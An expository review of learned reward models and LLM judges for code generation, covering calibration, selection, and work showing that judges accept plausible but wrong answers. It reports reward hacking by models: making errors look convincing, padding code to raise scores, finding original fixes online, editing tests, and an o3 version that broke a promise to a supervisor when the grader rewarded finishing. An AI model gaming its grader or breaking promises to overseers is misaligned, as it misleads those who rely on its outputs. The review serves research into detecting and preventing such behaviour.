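Early in the project, the team trained two reward models that were almost equally good at selection. Verifier A improved the share of issues solved by 4.7 percentage points and verifier B by 4.5. When the team used each as the reward for training a generator, the generator improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large.

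Selection depends only on the highest score, but reinforcement learning uses every score. In the team's method, a generator attempts each task 16 times. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The table shows the subtraction for four attempts and two imaginary judges.

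| Attempt | Reliable judge's score | Score minus average | Unreliable judge's score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.05 |

Both judges would select the same correct program. But the unreliable judge would train the generator toward both wrong programs and away from one of the correct ones. Its AUC is 0.5, because it scores the correct program higher in only two of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The reliable judge's AUC is 1.

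The appendix of *SWE-RM* argues mathematically that calibration also matters. It concludes that if the scores match how often the code is correct, training on them pushes the generator in the same average direction as training on actual correctness. This conclusion is too strong. A judge that gives 0.5 to every attempt, on tasks where half the attempts are correct, is perfectly calibrated, but the generator learns nothing because all the scores are equal. Halving every score would usually spoil the calibration without affecting the training, because dividing the scores by their standard deviation cancels the change. Calibration can still matter if the errors vary between attempts at the same task, or if the algorithm adds the score to another reward.

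The experiment with A and B doesn't show which property caused the collapse. Both models had 20,000 training examples, but A's came from several generators and sources and included two correct examples for every wrong one, while B's came from one generator and one source and included four wrong examples for every correct one. The experiment does show that selection gains are a poor guide to whether a score is safe to train on.

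AUC may also be a poor guide, at least as the team calculated it. They pooled all 16,000 patches, so nearly every pair compares patches for different issues. A judge can do well on such pairs by recognizing which issues are easy, but that doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue. This may explain the results of an older reward model, the SWE-Gym verifier. Its AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's patches was 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783, but selecting patches with it solved 51.2% of issues, slightly fewer than choosing at random. Its 32,000-token limit may also have contributed.

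### Combining the score with tests

The best training results came from using the reward model SWE-RM and tests together. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 plus its SWE-RM score, a finished patch that failed earned only its score, and an unfinished attempt earned its score minus 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, SWE-RM could never place a failing patch above a passing one and could only separate patches that had the same test result.

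The generator trained on both tests and SWE-RM's score solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. The difference is only 15 issues, with one attempt at each, so a repeat might give a noticeably different result. But the combination also came first on four other benchmarks, where training on SWE-RM's score alone and training on tests alone gave results within 1.3 points of each other. A generator trained with a poorly calibrated reward model, itself trained on only 5,000 examples, scored 8 to 15 points below the one trained on tests alone.

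This fits the advice in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026). The survey, which covers more than 50 papers, recommends using test results as the main reward wherever tests exist and learned scores as a supplement. The case for reward models is stronger for code without usable tests, where there are no test results to combine with the learned score.

### How much training data, and what kind

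Reward models trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew. Each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong program to get a mistakenly high score, and one such score is enough to make the model pick a wrong program. Models trained on more than 20,000 examples generally improved as candidates were added. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection only a little, but it separated correct from wrong patches more clearly. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the model trained on 100,000.

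The researchers also varied the ratio of correct to wrong examples while keeping the total fixed. The table shows the results on patches by Qwen3-Coder-Max, about 67% of which were correct.

| Correct to wrong examples | Share correct in training | AUC | Calibration error | Solved with best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
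| 1:4 | 20% | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The mix had little effect on selection but a large effect on calibration. A likely reason is that the model learns how common correct programs are in its training data. If only 11% are correct, it learns to give low scores, which are far too low for a generator that is right 67% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2:1 mix still had a lower calibration error than the even one on the weaker generator's patches, about half of which were correct. But the explanation suggests that a well-calibrated score could become miscalibrated as the generator improves, even if the judge recognizes bugs just as well as before.

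A model without this training may be a poor judge. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, tested a closely related Qwen model on more than 43,000 trajectories, and it rejected only 51 of the 14,704 that had failed their tests. They then trained it to write an analysis followed by a verdict, first on explanations by a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning with test results as the reward. The trained model was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for accepting every trajectory. It still accepted 36% of the trajectories that had failed and rejected 15% of those that had passed.

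### Reading the rest of the project

SWE-RM receives only the parts of a project that the agent looked at. Dockerless, the verifier that Zeng and colleagues built, can search the project itself. It starts from the issue and the developers' own fix, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break. For each question, a copy of the model searches the repository with read-only commands. The model then uses the answers to reach a verdict on the patch and, like SWE-RM, calculates a score from the probabilities of the two possible verdicts.

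In one case, a patch for the plotting library matplotlib solved the issue and passed the tests but looked quite different from the developers' fix. The DeepSWE verifier, an earlier reward model that does not search the repository, scored it 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the patch covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

On a balanced set of patches from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the DeepSWE verifier and 0.759 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without special training. Dockerless reached 0.783 with no questions and no searching, so the searching accounts for about a fifth of its lead over the DeepSWE verifier and about half of its lead over GPT-5.4. The developers' fix may explain some of the rest. Such a fix is available when the training tasks come from a project's history, but a user checking new code won't have one.

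Zeng and colleagues then trained a generator with Dockerless as the only reward and no test environments. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% to 62.0%, compared with 62.4% when the rewards came from real tests and no gain when they came from the DeepSWE verifier, though these differences amount to a few issues. The gains were larger on a benchmark covering several programming languages, at 2.3 points with Dockerless and 3.6 with tests. Training Dockerless required test results, but it could then supply rewards for tasks in new repositories without them.

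Some reward models score unfinished work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a small model that scores an agent's next action and requests alternatives only when they seem worthwhile. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports experiments showing that learned judges of unfinished trajectories can be sensitive to changes in the generator or in the software that connects it to its tools. Developers change both often, so these reward models may need regular retraining.

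### Learning from pairs of programs

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of YES and NO labels. The developer supplies two programs for the same task, one better than the other. The model gives each a score, and the training treats the probability that the first is better as

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second))).

If the better program scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the formula gives about 0.73. If they score 4 and 1, it gives about 0.95. Training widens the gap whenever the better program isn't far enough ahead. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. These scores are suitable for ranking programs, but they are not probabilities, so a developer who wants to accept or reject individual programs has to find a threshold by experiment.

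For *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on contest problems with carefully checked tests. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. CodeScaler ranked the correct program higher in 87.9% of random pairs. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average, and wrong ones scored 3.77. Zhu and colleagues call these scores well calibrated, but they measured only how well the scores rank and separate programs.

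CodeScaler worked better as a reward than the tests it had learned from. An 8-billion-parameter generator averaged 38.6% on four benchmarks after training on CodeScaler's scores and 37.0% after training on test results. For a 14-billion-parameter generator, the averages were 43.4% and 39.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the finer detail of a continuous score. Two older reward models, Skywork's and AceCodeRM, did worse than tests in the same comparison. CodeScaler's training also gave a reward of zero to any program with a syntax error, because a reward model might otherwise score broken code highly.

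The score is also quick to compute. Choosing among eight programs took 0.31 seconds per problem, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that wrote and ran its own tests and was about as accurate.

CodeScaler also made it possible to train on problems that had no tests. Zhu and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points over the untrained generator from the 24,000 contest problems alone, and 14.6 points after adding 20,000 problems without tests. The difference of about 1 point is modest support for the claim that reward models free training from its dependence on tests.

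### Scoring more than correctness

Themis, from May 2026, extends the method to five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The model's instructions can specify which criterion to apply, and its training data covers eight programming languages. Paul and colleagues assembled more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Many came from single-file changes on GitHub, where the new version is presumably better than the old one in the way its author intended. They used only merged changes, asked several language models to confirm the purpose of each change, and had a model write an instruction for which both versions could be responses.

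The training uses the comparison formula above with two additions. One keeps the model able to write the preferred program, so that it doesn't lose what it knows about code while learning to score. The other penalizes pairs of scores whose sum is far from zero, which stops the scores from drifting.

On a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the largest Themis model chose the better program in 94.3% of correctness pairs and 94.6% of security pairs. The comparison with CodeScaler shows that a model may learn little about qualities missing from its training. At 8 billion parameters, CodeScaler was right on 87.4% of correctness pairs but only 61.3% of speed pairs, while Themis scored 91.8% and 83.7%. Training on several criteria did not make Themis worse at judging correctness. A version trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on them, slightly below the full model.

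The benchmark probably favors Themis, because some of the pairs came from GitHub through the same selection process as Themis's training data, though from different projects and later dates. Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how well a single score threshold would separate correct programs from wrong ones across different tasks.

### Training a generator to rank its own programs

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, trained a model to rank its own programs, without a separate reward model. They had the model write 64 programs for each contest problem and ran the tests on all of them. They then divided the programs into groups of four and kept groups that contained both correct and wrong ones. The model ranked each group, and its reward was the share of correct-wrong pairs that it put in the right order. A group with two correct and two wrong programs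 has four such pairs. The ranking correct, wrong, correct, wrong gets three of them right, for a reward of 0.75.

The training improved the model's judgment, as intended, and also its code, although nothing in the training rewarded writing correct programs. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rose from 65.4% to 68.5% correct on a single attempt, nearly matching the 68.7% it had scored before the training by writing four programs and choosing one. With four programs, the trained model scored 72.6%. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the features a model learns to recognize wrong programs, such as missed edge cases, also help it avoid writing them.

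In one variation, the researchers trained the model to imitate correct rankings instead of rewarding its own rankings, which improved its judgment but not its code. In another, they rewarded it only for ranking a correct program first, and its single-attempt accuracy stayed between about 65% and 66%, compared with 68% when they rewarded the full ranking. As with SWE-RM, the order of the lower-ranked programs provided information that the top choice alone did not.

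### Gaps inherited from the tests

One objection is that a reward model can't be better than its labels. A model trained on tests that skip century years would learn to give the leap-year function a high score. Calibration has the same limit, because a well-calibrated SWE-RM score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of passing the tests. If a fifth of passing patches are wrong, as SWE-ABS found, and that share is the same at every score, a patch with that score has only about a 72% chance of being correct.

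The *SWE-RM* team expects a large and varied dataset to average out errors in the labels, which is reasonable if the errors are random. If the tests for one date function omit century years but those for a hundred others include them, the model can learn the rule from the hundred. But if test writers tend to neglect the same kinds of input, the labels will be wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging won't help. The team also drops tasks that no attempt solved. This removes tests that reject correct code, and the Qwen team found many more faulty tasks among those that a generator never solved. However, it doesn't remove tests that accept wrong code.

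Experiments by Zhu and colleagues confirm that the quality of a reward model's training labels affects the generator trained with it. They trained a second version of CodeScaler on KodCode, a dataset whose tests a language model wrote, and used both versions to train a generator on a third dataset. The generator did worse with the KodCode version on all three benchmarks they report, scoring 11.6% instead of 16.0% on problems from the contest site Codeforces. Another version, trained on labels that counted programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of their tests, was also a slightly worse reward on average.

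These results suggest that a reward model trained on well-tested problems could partly make up for poor tests on other problems. As a reward, CodeScaler beat KodCode's own tests by 1.7 points for both sizes of generator. However, it beat the carefully checked contest tests by 1.6 points for the smaller generator and 4.2 for the larger. If it were correcting bad tests, its advantage should be greater where the tests are worse. The gains seem to come mainly from having a continuous score.

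Labels from GitHub changes can capture some bugs that tests miss, because developers may have fixed them. Themis was trained on many such fixes, along with contest programs and bugs that the researchers inserted. But a fix shows only that the new version is better than the old one, and the new version may still contain other bugs.

The main evaluations of SWE-RM, CodeScaler, Dockerless and Jiao and colleagues' method also use tests to label programs as correct, so they can't reveal bugs that both the tests and the reward model miss. A direct check would take patches that passed their original tests and compare the reward model's scores for those that failed stronger tests with its scores for those that passed them. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the reward model couldn't detect the bugs the original tests missed.

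## The case that a judge measures plausibility, not correctness

Critics and reward models are useful only if their verdicts depend on whether the code is correct, and Zhou argues that they often depend on something else. A judge given a program but no reference solution can assess whether the program looks right, which is often much easier than working out whether it is right. The leap-year function could easily pass this check because it is short and tidy and applies the best-known part of the rule.

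A judge's random mistakes do limited harm, but Zhou claims that judges tend to accept wrong answers that look right. A generator trained on their verdicts can then raise its score by making its errors more convincing, without making fewer of them. Leike's argument that checking takes less work than writing doesn't resolve this problem, because the judge may not be checking whether the code is correct.

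### How large the gap can get

Zhou measures the problem with the judge–truth gap, the share of programs that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If *a* is the generator's accuracy, *F* the judge's false acceptance rate and *R* its false rejection rate, then

gap = (1 − *a*)*F* − *aR*.

Since *F* cannot exceed 1 and *R* cannot be negative, the gap is at most 1 − *a*. It reaches that limit only if the judge accepts everything.

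In Zhou's test on LiveCodeBench, 30.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs were correct, and the model accepted 44.5% of its own wrong ones. Wrong acceptances therefore made up 31.1% of all programs (0.699 × 0.445). The share of programs the model accepted was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, so it must also have rejected correct programs amounting to 3.6% of the total, or about 12% of the correct ones. About 54% of the programs it accepted were wrong.

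The same error rates would matter much less with a better generator. The table keeps *F* at 44.5% and *R* at 12% and changes only the generator's accuracy.

| Generator's accuracy | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap with this judge (points) | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 27.5 | 54% |
| 60% | 40 | 10.6 | 25% |
| 80% | 20 | −0.7 | 11% |
| 95% | 5 | −9.2 | 3% |

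Mistaken acceptances by the judge therefore affect weak generators on hard tasks the most, because more of their programs are wrong. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Suppose a generator makes eight attempts at a hard task and the judge accepts only one, which is wrong. If the algorithm subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, as in the training with SWE-RM, the wrong attempt gets a weight of 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.38. On an easier task, the judge might accept six correct attempts as well as the wrong one, which would then get a weight of only 0.38.

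In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with language-model judges as the only reward, and the model learned to exploit the judges only on hard problems. The judges had access to the right answer, and the exploits were crude, such as replying with a single bracket. The experiment therefore supports the point about hard tasks more than Zhou's point about plausibility.

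The limit of 1 − *a* is true by definition if *a* is the generator's accuracy at the time of measurement, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It could fail only if *a* is the accuracy before training and training makes the generator worse. Experiments can show how close a generator gets to the limit.

The limit also depends on true accuracy, which may be much lower than the pass rate on a test suite. For Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, the limit is 15 points under the original tests but about 42 under Ma and colleagues' stricter check. A strong generator can also have a high limit if its tests are weak or its tasks are hard enough.

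### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou's main training experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with whole-number answers, so every answer could be checked against a hidden key. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then scored them from 0 to 1 without access to the key. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to make the accepted answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The model then went through a second round.

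If all four answers to a question are wrong, the model can only learn from a pair of them which wrong answers the judge accepts. At the model's starting accuracy of about 21%, all four would be wrong on at least 39% of questions.

On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The final gap between acceptance and accuracy was 73.5 points, close to the limit of 79.1. Most of that gap existed before training, when the judge accepted 51 points more than it should have, and training added about 23 points.

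Because one model wrote and judged the answers, training might simply have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this by having the original, untrained model judge answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, its false acceptance rate was 65% for the earlier answers and 89% for the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later wrong answers it accepted were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than the earlier wrong answers it accepted, so the model had not just learned to pad its answers.

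A control experiment suggests that the judge's verdicts caused the gap between acceptance and accuracy to widen. Zhou kept the data and training method the same but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than one point, whereas training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. However, the model learned very little maths even with a perfect reward, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about how much a model could learn from a judge in a setting where it had more to gain.

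Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's extended reasoning and telling it to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. Other runs allowed reasoning or used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | False acceptance rate after training |
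|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, maths without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B, maths without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B, maths with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not given |

When the 4B model could reason, the gap was small because few of its answers were wrong, but the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because an answer with its full reasoning also gives the judge more to read. A harder benchmark did not always produce a large gap either. On difficult competition problems, where the 4B model was right 63.7% of the time with reasoning, the gap before any training was 8.6 points.

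### Choosing among 16 programs

The gap can also grow without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and judge all 1,920 of them. For each problem, the selection rule picked at random from the programs that the judge accepted. With one program per problem, the gap was 20 points. (This is lower than the earlier 27.5 because it counts every program, including those without a readable verdict.) With 16, the gap was 58.8 points. The judge accepted about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed the hidden tests, up from 27% with one program per problem.

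Much of this growth may come simply from sampling more programs per problem. Suppose a generator always solves 30% of problems and never solves the other 70%, and the judge has the error rates measured above and makes its errors independently. With one program per problem, the gap is about 27.5 points. With 16, the judge almost certainly accepts at least one program for every problem, so the gap approaches 70 points, while the share of correct selections stays at 30%.

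The judge in this example does not prefer wrong programs to right ones. A perfect judge would close the gap by rejecting every attempt at the unsolved problems, but it could not find additional correct programs. The flat pass rate in the real experiment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many problems had at least one correct program among the 16. The rise in acceptance is clearer evidence, because it means that a user who keeps generating programs until the judge accepts one learns very little from the acceptance.

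Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already made a similar argument about tests. For one problem with fixed error rates, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

*a*(1 − *R*) ÷ (*a*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *a*)*F*),

however many programs the user tries. Stroebl and colleagues studied two older sets of short programming tasks whose tests have limited coverage. They found that weaker models had more wrong programs accepted, so extra attempts could not bring them level with a sufficiently strong model. When wrong acceptances carried a cost, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Any checker that sometimes accepts wrong programs has this problem, whether it reads the code or runs it.

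### How far Zhou's results generalize

Zhou's generators had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small for models used to write or review code. In the maths runs, the judge had at most 256 tokens for each verdict, which left little room to check anything. The error rates from these experiments are unlikely to apply to a large model that can reason at length before it answers.

In the code experiment, Qwen3-8B accepted only 25.7% of the 1.7B model's wrong programs and about 95% of its correct ones. A judge that measured only plausibility, with no link to correctness, would accept both at the same rate. "Plausibility, not correctness" is therefore too strong a description of this judge. Plausibility and correctness overlap, and the overlap grows as the judge improves. But even with the 8B judge, the gap reached 37.8 points when the selection rule could choose from 16 programs.

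Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, fits the strong version of the claim much better. With strict instructions, it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With more lenient instructions, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. On the pool of 1,920 programs, changing the instructions moved the gap for the selected program from −10.6 to +72.2 points. The judge could barely tell correct programs from wrong ones, so its acceptance rate depended mostly on how Zhou worded the instructions.

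Training on a judge's verdicts doesn't always lead to exploitation. Zhou repeated the maths experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy hardly changed. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. Acceptance began about 41 points above accuracy in all five runs, so the judge accepted far too many answers even in the runs without exploitation. In the exploited runs, the share of answers cut off at the length limit also rose from 14% to at least 40%, so the exploit may have been quite different from the Qwen model's short, tidy errors.

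The biggest limitation for code is that Zhou trained generators only on maths. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team helps fill this gap by training a generator to build web pages, with several kinds of judge as the reward. When the judge read the source code and looked at screenshots, the generator learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its score. Giving the judge recordings of the page in use as well led to better test scores and did not encourage longer code. Some of the score was for visual quality, so the experiment does not test correctness alone, but it does show a generator exploiting a judge of real code during training.

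Agents have found other exploits. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer that greatly raised its pass rate by surrounding each explanation with the judge's preferred terms. Developers can block exploits like these once they notice them, but well-presented answers that contain a mistake, as in Zhou's maths runs, have no such obvious sign to look for.

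Zhou's results also suggest that a judge can often recognize wrong answers but fails to do so, because the false acceptance rate falls sharply when a capable judge must write its own answer first. Different judges may also miss the same errors, since models from other families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

### Why some learned rewards still work

*SWE-RM* is evidence that learned scores can measure more than plausibility, since training on them can produce more correct code. Training on its score combined with tests worked better than training on tests alone, and the score by itself did about as well as tests on four benchmarks. This may be because of how the judge was trained. Zhou's judges were general models following a prompt, whereas SWE-RM had learned from attempts labeled by running tests. Some of these attempts must have looked convincing but failed, so SWE-RM had a chance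 to learn to tell convincing code from correct code. Its input could also include results from tests that the agent had run.

Labels from tests are not enough by themselves, since the poorly calibrated reward model in the same study had them too.

The generator's accuracy probably also helped. After training with SWE-RM, it solved about half of SWE-bench Verified, more than twice the accuracy of the main model in Zhou's maths runs. The SWE-RM team also removed training tasks that were too easy or too hard, which would exclude many of the tasks where a wrong patch might be the only one to get a high score. But a generator that fails half its tasks could still have a gap of up to 50 points, so its accuracy can't fully explain the good result.

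The amount of optimization is a less convincing explanation. Zhou's maths training had only two rounds of at most 96 steps each, and the model still found ways to exploit the judge. More training might make a good reward model fail too. When SWE-RM's score was the only reward, the generator improved quickly at first but made weaker progress later, which the researchers attribute to errors in the score. The generator may have been learning to exploit those errors, or random errors may have slowed it down. Comparing the score with hidden test results throughout training would help separate these explanations.

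Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied which errors in a reward do harm in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, because a program can calculate exactly which reasons matter in this task. One flawed reward checked that an explanation cited enough reasons but did not penalize unnecessary ones, so the model learned to cite far too many. Its reported score reached 0.940, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The flawed rewards that still ranked better explanations above worse ones did no harm, and these included a language-model judge.

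That distinction fits the evidence on code and maths fairly well. A judge can make many errors and still be a useful reward if it ranks the generator's better attempts above its worse ones. The judge becomes dangerous when it gives high scores to a kind of wrong answer that the generator can easily produce. An average error rate measured before training may not reveal this, because the generator may rarely produce such answers until training rewards them.

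Running the code is one way to make a reward harder to exploit. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model wrote the tests, and the results of running them served as the reward. The code generator improved about as much as one trained with ground-truth labels. The model's judgment still affects the reward through its choice of tests, but a program must pass them.

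Generators can exploit tests too, so a reward based on tests also needs checking, though for different kinds of cheating. The Qwen team trained a generator on test results and used a separate monitor to look for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. On SWE-bench Verified, 41% of the generator's attempts passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and only 36% passed without triggering it. When the team penalized such shortcuts during training, the first figure fell to 0.7% and the second rose to 65%.

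### Models that learn to follow the grader

In Zhou's explanation, training makes accepted answers more common, whatever the reason they were accepted, so the generator doesn't need to represent the judge. But a model could also learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reward-seeking" and uses "grader" for any process that scores the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

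Reward-seeking is hard to measure because it usually looks the same as doing the task properly. If a grader rewards correct code, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the user's request will both write correct code. Højmark and colleagues created situations in which the two should behave differently. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.

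The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that didn't mention these preferences. Suppose the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The 40-point difference would mean that the model tended to follow the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because describing only the grader's might have led the model to treat them as the users' preferences too.

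Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the differences changed much less across stages. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular, rather than making the model more responsive to the documents in general.

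The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time with the first set and 9% with the second, while an early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before seeing any documents, so most of the difference came from the set that said the grader rewarded honesty.

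There is some evidence that the method measures what it is meant to. The researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average difference in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But the results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations.

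The experiments also did not measure whether the models wrote incorrect code to satisfy a judge. The results make this more plausible for heavily trained generators, because a model that follows its grader may write whatever the judge accepts. Such a model would differ from one that tries to write correct code only where the judge is wrong, so detecting the difference requires an independent check of the programs that the judge accepts.

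## The case for making the judge solve, check or run something first

After training on its own verdicts in Zhou's maths experiment, Qwen3-4B accepted about nine in ten of its own wrong answers. Yet the same model solved 93% of the problems when it wasn't shown a proposed answer, compared with only about 21% as a generator with its extended reasoning switched off. It could have caught nearly all of the errors by solving the problems itself, but it didn't do this when it was only asked to rate an answer.

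Results like this support a middle position on how far to trust judges. Its supporters trust a verdict more when the judge bases it on work that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks, such as solving the problem first or looking at what the program does when it runs.

### Writing an answer before judging one

A judge that starts by reading `return year % 4 == 0` may recall that leap years come every four years and check no further. Commit-first judging makes the judge write its own rule for leap years before it uses the code, though the code can stay in view throughout. A capable model will write that century years must also be divisible by 400, and it can then check the function for that case and find it missing.

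Zhou tested two ways of getting Qwen3-4B to solve a problem before judging an answer, using 128 maths questions. When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing answers cut the rate to 1.2%. Llama-3.1-8B improved similarly, to 3.5%. Hiding the proposed answer from the judge worked about as well as making it write its own answer first. On the full set of 1,319 questions, Qwen3-4B then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

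Zhou attributes the improvement to anchoring, meaning that a proposed answer pulls the judge toward it. But the judges may also have done different amounts of work. The ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens, which may have left it no room to solve the problem as instructed. In a later experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing an answer had 2,048 tokens and could reason at length. Giving the ordinary judge the same limit would show how much of the improvement comes from the order of the steps.

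### A limit on false acceptances

There is a simple argument for why committing first should help. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts a proposed answer only if the two match exactly. If it accepts a wrong answer, it must have made the same mistake itself. On problems where the proposed answer is wrong, therefore,

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy.

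Zhou calls this the independence bound. For Qwen3-4B, an accuracy of 93% gives a limit of 7%. The measured rate was 1.2%, because a maths problem has many possible wrong answers and two wrong answers usually differ. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether 1900 was a leap year, a judge that gets it wrong will match every wrong answer.

The bound can also reveal that a judge isn't working independently. The judge that Zhou told to solve the problem itself had a false acceptance rate ten times the limit, so it can't have been comparing the proposed answer with an independent one of its own. Zhou converts the excess into a minimum amount of information that must have leaked from the proposed answer into the judge's:

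2 × (0.719 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits.

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The calculation assumes that the judge followed its instructions to solve the problem and compare answers. A judge that skipped the working would also exceed the limit, but nothing could have leaked into its own answer because it would not have one.

Exact matching also causes false rejections, which the bound doesn't cover. If a judge gets a problem wrong, it rejects every correct answer to it. Qwen3-4B rejected only 3% of correct answers on school maths this way, but a judge that could solve 60% of a harder set of tasks might reject about 40% of a stronger generator's correct solutions. Leike's case for AI-assisted supervision depended on checking work being easier than producing it, and a judge that must solve the task first loses much of that advantage.

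The method held up when Zhou used it as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, although the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat. Zhou then repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as the generator and Qwen3-4B solving each problem blind. None of the three runs led to exploitation, whereas two of the same three did when Gemma judged its own answers.

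### Why committing first helps less with code

For code, Zhou reused the 1,920 LiveCodeBench programs, 16 for each problem. The judge now had to outline its own algorithm before judging each program. In a second version, the judge had to write a complete, runnable program instead of an outline. The table gives the judge–truth gap for the selected program, in percentage points.

| Qwen3 judge | Ordinary judging | Outline first | Runnable program first |
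|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4B | not given | 30.8 | not given |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14B | not given | 22.5 | 19.7 |

The 8B judge improved far less than the judges had on maths. Its gap fell to zero with one program per problem, but with 16 to choose from, it still accepted many more of the selected programs than were correct. Zhou reports that committing helps every judge larger than 1.7B, but gives before-and-after figures only for the 8B model.

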